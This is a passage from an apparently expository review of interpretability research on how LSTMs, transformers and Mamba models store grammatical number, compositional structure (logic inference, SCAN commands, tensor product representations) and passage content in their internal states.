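At "boys", the forget gate clears the old content while the input gate lets in a negative value, which represents "plural" in this unit. Over the next three words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so "car" cannot overwrite the stored value. Even a forget gate of 0.9 would preserve 73 per cent of that value over three words. If the subject is singular, this unit's input gate stays nearly shut and unit 988 stores the number instead, also as a negative value.

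The output gate opens at "car", because the LSTM must predict the verb next. The stored value then appears in the hidden state, where the output weights raise the probability of plural verbs and lower that of singular ones. These weights form separate groups for singular and plural verbs, unlike the weights of two units that the researchers picked for comparison.

The actual gates followed this pattern, except that the input gate was still slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this could help with compound nouns, whose number depends on the second noun. In "the boy scouts", for example, the LSTM has to replace the singular "boy" with the plural "scouts".

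### A unit that tracks the distance to the verb

The number units have to store "boys" and ignore "car", although both are nouns. To find out what controls their gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They labelled each word with its syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at that point. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth usually increases with a word's position in the sentence, so they sampled 4,033 words in a way that separated the two.

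A linear probe on all the units together explained 85 per cent of the variation in depth. Several units had unusually large weights in this probe. The activation of one of them, unit 1150, rose from the subject until the main verb and then dropped sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between the two.

Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units. For each of them, the relevant part of the calculation is:

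```
forget gate = σ(… + w_f h_1150),   w_f > 0
input gate  = σ(… + w_i h_1150),   w_i < 0
```

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates of the two number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so new nouns don't overwrite the stored number. After the verb, unit 1150 turns negative and has the opposite effect, so the number units can store the number of the next subject. Its weights to the two forget gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average of the other incoming connections, and its weights to the input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below average.

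The weights match the plots well, but the causal evidence is weaker than for the number units. On most sentences with an attractor, removing the syntax units as a group lowered accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size. Removing unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so the gates probably depend on other units too.

### Units that follow the latest noun

The LSTM can handle "The boys greet" without units 776 and 988, so number must also be stored elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe at the subject on all the cells except those two, then tested it at each later word. They used only sentences in which the first two nouns differ in number, such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy".

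They scored the probe by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen plural example a higher "plural" score than a randomly chosen singular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC stayed fairly high until the word before the second noun, then fell to 0.

An AUC of 0 means that the probe gets the order wrong every time, whereas an AUC of 0.5 would mean that the information had disappeared. The remaining units had switched from encoding the number of "boy" to encoding the number of "cars", using the same code, and the two nouns always differ in number in these sentences. A new probe trained at "cars" could therefore have scored perfectly by learning to reverse the answer. These units would then have seemed to retain the subject's number, when they encoded only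 that of the latest noun.

Lakretz and colleagues found ten short-range number units that behave this way. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units did. The LSTM thus has two stores for number, one that changes with every noun and one that keeps the subject's number until the verb.

The two stores can explain much of the changing code that the first team found. Suppose the ten short-range and two long-range units each hold +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and a probe trained at the subject weights them equally. At a plural subject, its total is 12. After a singular attractor, the ten short-range units have switched and the total is 2 − 10 = −8, so the probe's output is "singular". A probe trained on states after the attractor has to rely on the two long-range units, and it stays correct until the verb. The code changes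 again around the verb, when the output gates open and the short-range units switch to the verb's number. This example shows how two units can hold a steady memory while the pattern across the whole state changes, but real units do not all use the same scale, and neither team tested this explanation directly.

The teams' observations on errors are harder to reconcile. The first team found that when the LSTM made an error, the number was often wrong from the subject onwards. Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, and suspected interference from the short-range units. The difference may come from the sentences. Lakretz and colleagues used 20 familiar nouns, whose number the LSTM would rarely get wrong, while the first team used sentences from a corpus. If both kinds of error occur, that would also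 explain why a correction at the subject removed only some errors.

### One sentence inside another

The first noun is the subject in every sentence in the table above, so a network could get them all right by using the number of the first noun and ignoring structure. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tests sentences with two subjects and two verbs, where this rule fails.

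The study used Italian, where singular and plural verb forms are more evenly balanced than in English. It examined an LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues and 19 others trained for the study with different random starting weights. In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit for grammatical number had gates that behaved like those of the English units. Some of these units encoded only the plural, while seven encoded both singular and plural, with opposite signs.

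The memory was a little less concentrated than in English. In the original Italian LSTM, removing the most important unit, 815, reduced accuracy on a plural subject before a singular noun from 94 to 75 per cent. Averaged over all 20 LSTMs, accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed two units. They found a similarly small set of units for grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives share with the noun they describe.

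With so few units, the LSTM should be able to carry only one number at a time over a long distance. The researchers tested this prediction with four sentence types. In translation, they were:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Short successive | The son says that the boy loves … |
| Long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows … |
| Short nested | The son that the boy observes avoids … |
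| Long nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids … |

In the successive sentences, the first verb comes before the second subject, so the LSTM can reuse the same number unit. It made almost no errors on the second verb, even when the two subjects differed in number. In the plots, the number unit returned to about zero after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number. This rules out at least the simplest form of the first-noun rule.

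In the nested sentences, the LSTM has to keep track of the outer subject while it processes the inner one. It usually got the outer verb right, but it made many more errors on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number. It still did better than chance on the inner verb in the short version, where the short-range units still hold the number of the adjacent subject, but worse than chance in the long version. For example, when the LSTM has to predict "loves" in "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves", its long-range unit holds the plural of "sons" and its short-range units hold the plural of "fathers", so neither holds the singular of "girl".

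The researchers then tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students on the same types of sentence. The words appeared one at a time, every half second, and the students had to press a key when they noticed a mistake. Of the 540 sentences each student saw, a third were correct, a third had a verb of the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, some with other kinds of mistake. As with the LSTM, a difference in number between the two subjects caused more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject. However, lengthening the inner clause did not significantly increase this effect in the students, who remained slightly above chance on the inner verb even in the long nested sentences (p = 0.028).

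That last difference between people and the LSTM is less certain than it looks. The LSTM chose between two verb forms, while the students had to detect a wrong one, and the researchers counted only missed mistakes as errors. Students who readily accepted doubtful sentences would therefore miss more mistakes than students who rejected them, even if their memory were equally good. The finding that inner verbs are harder than outer ones is less affected by this problem, because it compares the same students on two positions in the same sentences.

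Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the LSTM does not process nesting recursively, since a recursive procedure would treat each level the same way. They add that people may also have a limit, though a higher one, because three levels of nesting are almost impossible to understand. A follow-up, *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021), trained LSTMs on artificial sentences with deeper nesting. These networks again developed memory in a few units and retained the first and most recent nouns best. Many of them detected a missing verb unless it was the middle one, which people also overlook. According to the 2020 study, networks trained on up to five levels failed on deeper ones, so more training raised the limit but did not remove it.

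### Singular as the default

When Lakretz and colleagues removed more units from the Italian LSTMs, accuracy on plural subjects before singular nouns fell to about 10 per cent, far below chance. They interpret this as a default to the singular, which the network overrides only when it has stored a plural. The singular noun, or attractor, probably contributed too. But accuracy fell less in all 20 networks when a singular subject came before a plural noun, and the attractor alone cannot explain that difference.

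The English results are less clear. The 2019 study proposed a preference for the plural, because English plural verbs share their form with the infinitive, which makes that form more common. This would fit the intact LSTM's lower score on "The boy near the cars". However, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy on "The boys near the cars", even though both nouns are plural, while removing the singular unit had little effect on "The boy near the car". This suggests that the singular is the default, and the 2020 study cites separate work that found the same default in the English LSTM.

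Transformers show a similar asymmetry. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, split the activations of Pythia-70M, a small transformer, into features. Removing the "plural" features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs. The corresponding "singular" features had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks the plural and treats its absence as singular, and report similar results for two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

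### Small mechanisms in transformers

An LSTM with 1,300 units stored the subject's number in only one or two of them. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that gates encourage this, because each gate controls a single unit. But gates cannot be the only reason, since transformers, which have no recurrent gates, also concentrate number in a few components.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed agreement through the training of Pythia-1b, a transformer with a billion parameters. By about 1.4 per cent of the way through training, the model was right on 99 per cent of sentence pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Many neurons contributed at that stage. The behaviour then stayed much the same, but the mechanism shrank and moved to a different attention head, a component that copies information between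 words. In the final model, 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the signal, which passed through the head along a single dimension. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) had already found an attention head in Gemma 2B that writes the subject's number along one direction.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found transformer features that detect the subject's number, others that detect the start of a phrase modifying the subject, and others that promote a singular or plural verb. This division of work resembles the one between the LSTM's number and syntax units. Unlike the LSTM, a transformer can attend to the subject when it reaches the verb, so it does not have to preserve the number at every word in between.

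Other kinds of agreement seem to share some of the same mechanisms. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traced the grammatical number of words such as "this" and "those" to two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models and found that different types of agreement rely on overlapping units. Setting the most relevant 1 per cent of units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop varied from 0.8 to 20.9 points between models, so these units were far from essential in some of them.

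Transformers generally do well on agreement. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, reports median accuracy above 85 per cent in every agreement category of a widely used English test. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models still struggle with complex structures that people also find hard, and suggests that the models may rely on specific patterns instead of a general rule.

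### A counterpart in Mamba

The closest parallel in a state-space model is a recall test by Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025). In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, they gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked it to complete one. The model recalled the first and last statements best.

To find out where it stored the first one, the researchers looked at how much each channel (the part of a layer's state that handles one input dimension) retains over the whole list. They multiplied the retention factors A_t of all the steps after the first:

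```
M = A_2 × A_3 × … × A_T
```

A channel counted as long-term memory if M was at least 0.7 for more than 70 per cent of its entries. Over 100 tokens, this requires an average retention factor of about 0.996. These channels were concentrated in certain layers. Setting their retention factors to zero during the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels, sharply reduced recall of that statement. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, but had to intervene on more layers to get a strong effect.

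Like units 776 and 988, these channels keep early information because they forget very slowly. But the experiment does not show that they can select a subject and ignore an attractor. In the LSTM, unit 1150 can help with this because the number units' gates depend on the state of their own layer. A Mamba layer's gates depend only on the vectors of the current token and the few tokens just before it, so when the subject is further back, an earlier layer must already have added the sentence structure to those vectors. A search for a counterpart to unit 1150 should therefore start in the layers below.

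## Composed meaning in logical inference and movement commands

A network has to store only whether the subject is singular or plural to choose between "is" and "are". It needs more information to work out what follows from a sentence, because "all Germans love some Romans" and "some Germans love all Romans" contain the same words but make different claims. Researchers have studied this with small artificial languages whose rules determine the meaning of every sentence.

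### Seven relations between sentences

*Recognizing Logical Entailment* (Mul, 2018) defines a language with five nouns (Romans, Italians, Germans, Europeans and children), four verbs (fear, hate, like and love), the quantifiers "all" and "some", and the word "not". Each sentence has a quantifier, noun, verb, quantifier and noun, in that order. "Not" can precede any of these except the second quantifier, which gives 6,400 sentences of five to nine words. The background facts include that all Romans are Italians and that loving someone implies liking them.

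The task is to determine how the truth of one sentence constrains the truth of another. There are seven possible answers, and an automatic theorem prover supplied the correct one for each sentence pair. In the table, the first sentence is always "all Germans love all Romans", and Germans and Romans are assumed to exist.

| Relation | Condition | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment | If the first is true, so is the second, but not the reverse | some Europeans like some Italians |
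| Backward entailment | If the second is true, so is the first, but not the reverse | all Europeans love all Italians |
| Equivalence | Both are true or both are false | not some Germans not love some Romans |
| Negation | Exactly one is true | not all Germans love all Romans |
| Alternation | Both can be false, but not both true | all Germans not love all Romans |
| Cover | Both can be true, but not both false | some Europeans not love some Italians |
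| Independence | None of the above | all children love all Germans |

A GRU with 128 hidden units reads the two sentences separately. Further layers then compare the two final states and choose a relation. Each final state therefore has to hold whatever information about its sentence the comparison might need.

Mul trained the network on just under 30,000 of the 41 million possible pairs and tested it on pairs of new sentences. The GRU averaged 96.0 per cent accuracy, an LSTM 94.6 and a simple recurrent network 87.3. A baseline that adds up the word vectors, and so ignores word order, reached 51.3 per cent. The better of two tree-structured networks scored 94.1. Adding brackets to the GRU's input to mark grammatical structure made almost no difference.

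The training data contain nearly 60,000 sentences, but at most 6,400 different ones, so each appears at least about nine times on average. The test sentences did not appear in training. A baseline that ignores word order scored low, which shows that the task requires more than recognising words.

To check that the GRU was responsible for the result, Mul randomised its weights and left the later layers unchanged. Accuracy fell to 22.0 per cent. This control is weak because the later layers had been trained on the original GRU's states and would fail on any unfamiliar encoding. Retraining them on the random GRU's states would have been a fairer test, since untrained encoders can preserve much of the information in a sentence.

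### Negation as a mirror image

Mul also used principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the directions in which they vary most, to examine how the sentence vectors were arranged. One plot showed about 400 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they begin with "not". The two halves of the plot were nearly mirror images, with a straight line separating the sentences from their negations. Because "not" is the first word, its effect must have lasted through the five to eight words that followed.

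A mirror image fits negation well because reflecting a point twice returns it to where it started, just as negating a sentence twice restores its meaning. If "not" added a fixed vector to the state, the negated sentences would form a shifted copy of the originals instead. But Mul judged the symmetry by eye, in two dimensions out of 128, and used only pairs the network had classified correctly. The separation could also come partly from the word "not" itself. A sharper test would use sentences that mean the same but begin differently, such as "not all Germans love all Romans" and "some Germans not love some Romans". If the layout follows meaning, these two should lie on the same side of the line.

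In a plot of about 4,000 sentences, those with "like" or "love" formed one cluster, and those with "fear" or "hate" formed two, divided by the second quantifier. Verbs and second quantifiers come fairly late in the sentence, so the GRU's clusters might partly reflect better retention of recent words. Recency cannot explain the whole pattern, because the same two features also shaped the clusters of the best tree-structured network, which does not read from left to right.

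Mul then trained linear probes on the GRU's hidden state after each word.

| Property | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Type of the current word (quantifier, noun, verb or "not") | 99.9 |
| Whether "not" came just before it | 99.5 |
| Its depth in the syntax tree (three levels) | 99.1 |
| Its position in the sentence | 75.3 |
| Its monotonicity direction | 62.5 |

The three highest scores are weak evidence of composed meaning. The current word alone determines its type, and remembering a "not" for one step is easy. Even depth requires no parsing in this rigid grammar, because it follows from the word's type, whether the word comes before or after the verb, and whether a "not" is attached to it.

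Monotonicity is closer to meaning. A word is upward monotone if the sentence stays true when a more general word replaces it, and downward monotone if the sentence stays true when a more specific word does. In "all Italians love some Germans", "love" is upward monotone because "like" can replace it, and "Italians" is downward monotone because "Romans" can. The probe correctly labelled most words that have no direction, such as quantifiers, but only slightly favoured the right direction for the others. Mul concludes that the GRU probably does not reason with monotonicity.

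The probe's failure is weak evidence that the GRU's state lacks the information needed to determine a verb's direction. The direction reverses if the sentence begins with "not", and reverses again if "not" precedes the verb. It therefore depends on whether the number of these "nots" is odd or even. No weighted sum of two separate signs can express that, so a linear probe would fail even if the state recorded both signs perfectly. The GRU might store the signs and leave the later, nonlinear layers to combine them.

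### New lengths and new words

A network that composes meanings should handle sentences longer than its training examples. Mul tested this in two ways, with the following results in per cent.

| Network | Trained on 5–7 words, tested on 8 and 9 | Trained on 5, 7 and 8 words, tested on 6 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 47.9 | 28.8 |
| LSTM | 54.5 | 88.8 |
| GRU | 51.9 | 90.4 |

Mul argues that a network trained on an unbroken range of lengths learns that no others exist, whereas one trained with a gap at six can learn that others might. But the second test is also easier. The grammar allows 1,600 sentences of six words, with one "not" in any of four places, and only 400 of nine words. If the test set has similar proportions, most of its sentences are shorter than the longest ones in training. In the first test, every sentence was longer than any in training. The 90.4 per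 cent is therefore mainly evidence that the GRU can handle sentences whose length falls between those it was trained on. That is still an achievement, given how badly the simple network did.

To test the GRU on new words, Mul retrained it with fixed GloVe vectors, which summarise how words occur together in a large body of text. The best of these networks scored 97.1 per cent. Mul then replaced words in the test sentences with words the GRU had never read, supplying only their GloVe vectors. Replacing "love" with "adore" reduced accuracy on the affected sentences from 97.0 to 92.5 per cent, but replacing "hate" with "detest" reduced it from 97.4 to 48.2. Replacing "Germans" with "Polish" barely reduced accuracy, while replacing it with "Spanish" lowered accuracy to 62.9. When Mul replaced all five nouns with similar ones (Parisians, French, Polish, Eurasians and students), accuracy was 86.7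 per cent. Replacing them with animals, religious groups or Americans lowered it to between 56 and 59.

In *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, Mul and Zuidema (2019) argue that storing examples and generalising locally cannot explain these results. The successes suggest that the GRU applies one procedure to different nouns, but the sharp drop for distant topics is what local generalisation would produce. The failures are also ambiguous, because a GRU that composed perfectly would still make errors if it misinterpreted the vector for "detest".

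### Tensor product representations

The probes and plots pick out single features of a state. Another approach is to propose a formula for the whole state and check whether the network still works when the formula's output replaces that state. The best-known candidate is Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation (1990), which describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as a position. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The outer product f ⊗ r multiplies each number in f by each number in r, and the representation is the sum of the outer products for all the pairs.

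For "jump twice", the calculation might be:

```
jump  = (1, 2)      first  = (1,  1)
twice = (3, 1)      second = (1, −1)

jump ⊗ first  =  [ 1   1 ]      twice ⊗ second  =  [ 3  −3 ]
                 [ 2   2 ]                         [ 1  −1 ]

sum  =  [ 4  −2 ]
        [ 3   1 ]
```

Adding the two word vectors without roles would give (4, 3) in either order. With roles, reversing the words changes the table's rows to (4, 2) and (3, −1).

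The parts can also be recovered from the sum. Multiplying each row of the sum by (½, ½) gives 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1 and 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for "jump". This works because (½, ½) gives 1 when multiplied by the vector for "first" and 0 when multiplied by the vector for "second". In general, exact recovery requires that no role vector be a weighted sum of the others.

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) reported that such sums closely approximate the states of recurrent autoencoders. However, the researchers had to specify the roles themselves, which is difficult when nobody knows how the network organises its input.

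### Learning the roles in SCAN

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced ROLE, a method that learns the roles. They applied it to a network trained on SCAN, a set of 20,910 movement commands from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). The network must translate each command into actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump. "Walk after run" reverses the order of the two commands.

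A GRU encoder with 100 hidden units read the command, and a decoder produced the actions from the encoder's final state alone. With commands divided at random between training and testing, the network got 98.47 per cent of test commands completely right.

ROLE approximates the encoder's final state E:

```
E ≈ W (f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + … + f_T ⊗ r_T) + b
```

Here f_t is a learned vector for the word at position t, r_t is its role vector, and W and b convert the sum into 100 numbers. An LSTM reads the command in both directions and assigns each word weights over 50 learned role vectors, and r_t is the weighted average of these vectors. Extra terms in the training loss push the weights towards a single role per word and discourage the same role for two words. Training adjusts all these parts of ROLE together to reduce the squared difference between its output and E, without using the actions.

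Soulos and colleagues then gave the approximated state to the original decoder and counted how often the decoder still produced the correct actions. They compared the learned roles with several sets of roles they had designed by hand.

| Roles | Correct outputs (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Learned, with weighted averages | 94.83 |
| Learned, one role per word, with the other vectors refitted | 92.44 |
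| Learned, one role per word, without refitting | 81.71 |
| The two neighbouring words | 44.00 |
| Position counted from both ends | 10.72 |
| Position counted from the right | 6.96 |
| Position counted from the left | 6.68 |
| The same role for every word | 4.52 |
| Position in a tree | 4.31 |

A list of words with their positions identifies a command exactly, yet approximations that used position roles almost always failed. An approximation therefore has to contain the right information and also match the form in which the GRU stores the command.

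ROLE's own LSTM may do some of the composing, just as a powerful probe can compute an answer by itself. Weighted averages of roles could carry information about the rest of the command. The 92.44 per cent for single roles limits this concern, since ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles when forced to choose one per word, but the choice of role still depends on other words. In a single command, for example, "opposite" has role 8 if the command ends in "twice", role 34 if it ends in "thrice", and role 2 if it ends in neither.

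The researchers described the role assignments with 47 handwritten rules, which predict all the roles correctly in 98.7 per cent of commands. The decoder could use some roles to determine the order of the actions, since role 30 occurs only with the word "and" and role 17 occurs only in commands with "after". Most other roles mark positions within a subcommand, such as the last word, where "twice" or "thrice" would appear.

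### Swapping one constituent

To test whether the individual parts affect the output, Soulos and colleagues subtracted one word's contribution from the GRU's actual state and added another's. In "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", the word "run" has role 11. Replacing it with "look" requires only one change:

```
E_new = E − W(f_run ⊗ r_11) + W(f_look ⊗ r_11)
```

The decoder then produced "look" in place of "run" and left the other actions unchanged. The researchers next replaced "jump", "left", "twice" and "opposite" in the same state, and the output was correct after every step. They report high accuracy across many commands, even after long series of swaps. They did not swap "and" or "after", because these words change too many of the other roles.

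Some swaps affect more than the word being swapped. Changing "jump opposite left" to "jump around left" gives "around" a different role from the one "opposite" had and also moves "left" from role 26 to role 22, so the researchers have to replace two of the three contributions. The more contributions a swap replaces, the more it resembles the earlier test that replaced the whole state. The clearest evidence for separate parts therefore comes from swaps like "run" to "look", which don't change the other words' roles.

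These swaps are stronger evidence that the network uses the encoded information than the logic experiments, where Mul decoded and plotted states but did not alter them. They do not show that the state contains the command's meaning, though. The state's fillers are the words of the command, so it holds "twice" rather than a second jump. A state that held only a parsed copy of the command would pass the same test if the decoder worked out the actions.

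The logic task puts more pressure on the network to represent meaning, because it has to recognise that differently worded sentences are equivalent. But the layers that compare the two sentence vectors could also be what recognises this equivalence. Researchers could help settle this by reflecting one sentence vector across the line between sentences and their negations. If the network uses this layout, its answer should change from equivalence to negation.

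Using ROLE, Soulos and colleagues found no evidence of compositional structure in the vectors of encoders trained on ordinary English, although they do not consider the result definitive. For skip-thought vectors, giving every word the same role produced a slightly better approximation than the learned roles did. For InferSent, another sentence encoder, learned roles reduced the error by only about 7 per cent. They suggest that the usual training tasks do little to encourage compositional structure, since a model that ignores word order can do very well on natural language inference.

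### Familiar combinations and new ones

The GRU scored 98.47 per cent when the commands were divided at random, so the training set contained commands very similar to every test command. Lake and Baroni also tested longer action sequences and words that had appeared only in isolation during training. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), recurrent networks were almost perfect on the random division and very poor on these two tests. In the best-known test, "jump" appears in training only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" also appear in many kinds of longer commands. A person who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but standard recurrent networks almost always failed to do this.

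*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that even success on SCAN would not necessarily demonstrate strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used longer commands that combined familiar words in new ways, such as "jump around right". It found considerably more generalisation, but still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose systematically. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported much better results on SCAN from a recurrent architecture that processes syntax and semantics separately.

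An encoder can produce well-structured states for familiar commands and still fail in these ways. ROLE describes those states but not how the encoder computes them, and the same weights may not produce the right sum for "jump twice" if training never combined those words. Soulos and colleagues suggest that the GRU's complicated role scheme might explain why such networks generalise badly, but they did not apply ROLE to a network trained on one of the harder divisions.

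The formula also allows a less systematic code. SCAN has only 13 different words, and ROLE uses a vector of 100 numbers for each word and a vector of 50 for each role. These vectors are large enough for W to assign an unrelated vector to every pair of word and role. "Jump" in one role could then have nothing in common with "jump" in another, yet the sums would still fit and the swaps would still work. The SCAN results therefore show that the state is close to a sum of parts, but not that a word contributes consistently across roles.

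McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested for this consistency. They trained GRUs and other networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, and approximated the encoders' states using roles that count positions from both ends. With these approximations, the GRU decoders gave the right output more than 99 per cent of the time, and swapping letters inside the states worked almost perfectly. They then fitted new approximations on lists that lacked certain combinations, such as C in third place, and tested them on lists that contained those combinations.

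If each combination had its own unrelated vector, the approximation could at best place the familiar letters correctly and order the others at random. With n unfamiliar combinations, it would be right 1/n! of the time, or one time in six when n is 3. The approximations of the GRUs did well above this level on lists with several unfamiliar combinations, so a letter's contribution in one position helps to predict its contribution in another. However, the GRUs' own training data included all these combinations. The result therefore describes how they encode familiar input, not how they would handle a new combination, which the "jump" test measures.

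In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) extended the method to simple recurrent networks and LSTMs as well as GRUs, all of which copied or reversed lists of six numbers. On average, the approximations kept the output correct 99.97 per cent of the time and captured about 94 per cent of the variation in the states. The remaining variation apparently made almost no difference to these tasks.

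Linear probes on the same states identified the number at every position almost perfectly in the simple networks, but were less accurate at some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs, even though the decoders recovered those numbers without error. This may be because the numbers at some positions change the state much less than others, as older inputs do in the toy GRU, so a decoder can find them only after accounting for the larger changes.

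The same kind of swap works in a large transformer. McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of change to the internal vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, while it worked on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. On average, the model responded as if its input had changed accordingly in 90.3 per cent of cases. For example, they could move "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Editing only a word's own vectors worked almost as well for changing the word's identity, but much less well for moving it to a different role, because the vectors of other words also carry information about the structure. A recurrent encoder with a single final state has to keep information about both word identity and structure in one vector.

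## What Mamba language models keep and lose

The sentences and commands in these experiments were short, but a language model may need information from hundreds or thousands of words back. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how far back an LSTM language model used its context by removing, shuffling or replacing distant words at test time. When they removed text beyond about 150 tokens back in newspaper text, or 250 in Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by only 1 per cent. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back did not make the predictions worse, but replacing them with unrelated text did. The LSTM therefore seems to have used distant text mainly as a guide to the topic. It used more than 200 tokens of context to predict rare words, but only the last ten to predict words such as "the".

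Removing context shows only which earlier words influence the output. The state may also contain words that the model never uses again, so researchers have examined Mamba's state directly.

### Rebuilding text from the state

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to recover whole passages from Mamba's state. They had a frozen, pretrained Mamba model read a passage, then copied its final state into a second Mamba model, the decoder, which they trained to reproduce the passage. The decoder starts from the same pretrained weights, but the only information it receives about the passage is the recurrent state of every layer and a small buffer of each layer's most recent inputs. They used models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained a separate decoder for each passage length, from 4 to 256 tokens.

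They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures the overlap between two texts and gives 100 for a perfect match. For the 130-million-parameter model, the score was 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. For individual tokens, they calculated an omission rate:

```
omission rate = 1 − (occurrences in the rebuilt text) / (occurrences in the original)
```

This measure ignores position, so a token that reappears in the wrong place still counts as kept.

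The losses are not due to a lack of space. The smallest model has 24 layers, each with a recurrent state of 1,536 × 16 numbers, or about 590,000 numbers in total. A 256-token passage takes up about 4,000 bits at 16 bits per token, and would fit in 128 of those numbers at 32 bits each. But predicting the next token seldom requires the exact wording of earlier text. Larger models, which also have larger states, generally did better, although the 790-million-parameter model beat the 1.4-billion one at lengths of 64 and 256.

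The paper gives conflicting accounts of which part of a passage suffers most. According to the text, tokens at the beginning go missing up to six times as often as tokens at the end, but according to the caption of the figure it cites for this, there are more errors at later positions. Both statements could be true if they refer to different measures. If a decoder that writes from left to right skips an early word, every later word ends up in the wrong position, even if the decoder remembered them all.

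Other evidence points to an advantage for recent tokens, with some exceptions. Hossain and colleagues cite a proof that a token's influence in Mamba decays exponentially with distance. However, Airlangga and colleagues found that Mamba also recalled the first statement in a list well, because some of its channels lose information very slowly. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, prove that a Mamba layer can use its input-dependent coefficients to counteract the decay, so how long a token's influence lasts depends on what the model has learned to do with it.

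### Rare tokens and predictable ones

The decoders recovered some kinds of text much better than others. In news passages of 256 tokens, numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech, at 50.8 per cent with the smallest model and 22.7 per cent with the largest. When a decoder got a number wrong, it usually got most of the digits wrong. Among names, those of organisations had the highest omission rates, at 35.8 and 12.3 per cent respectively.

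Whole passages differed in the same way. With the smallest model and 256 tokens, the ROUGE score was 69.7 for web pages but 41.6 for mathematics problems. It was 65.3 for tweets in Standard American English and 59.7 for matching tweets in African American Vernacular English. It was 0.5 for sequences of random numbers.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that rarity in the training data is partly responsible. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each distinct determiner (such as "the" or "this"), the category with the lowest omission rate. Punctuation does not fit this pattern. Each distinct punctuation token occurred 584 times on average, compared with 205 for verbs and 30 for nouns, yet the largest model's decoder omitted punctuation more often than verbs or nouns.

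Numbers are also hard to predict from the words around them, which the decoder can use because it is a language model. A decoder that has just written "the United States of" will probably add "America" even if the state has lost that word. If the decoder already gives the right word a probability of 0.8, it needs only 0.3 bits from the state to identify it, whereas it needs 10 bits for a number that could equally be any of 1,000 values. Two words can therefore have very different omission rates even if Mamba retains the same amount of information about each.

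The paper's finding that the omission rate rose with Mamba's perplexity on the passage supports this explanation. But rare tokens also tend to be unpredictable, so the study cannot separate the two causes. Starting the decoder from the state of an unrelated passage would show how much of the score comes from guessing, but the study reports no such baseline.

Decoder errors can also make the state look worse than it is. In one test, each passage was a single token repeated several times. The decoder for 8-token passages usually produced the right token but kept repeating it until it reached the limit of 300. Every passage in its training had exactly 8 tokens, so it could have stopped correctly without any information from the state, and the failure was the decoder's. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors may account for some of the omissions elsewhere. The omission rates are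 therefore better evidence of which tokens are harder to recover than of how much the state has lost.

### Reading concepts with a Jacobian lens

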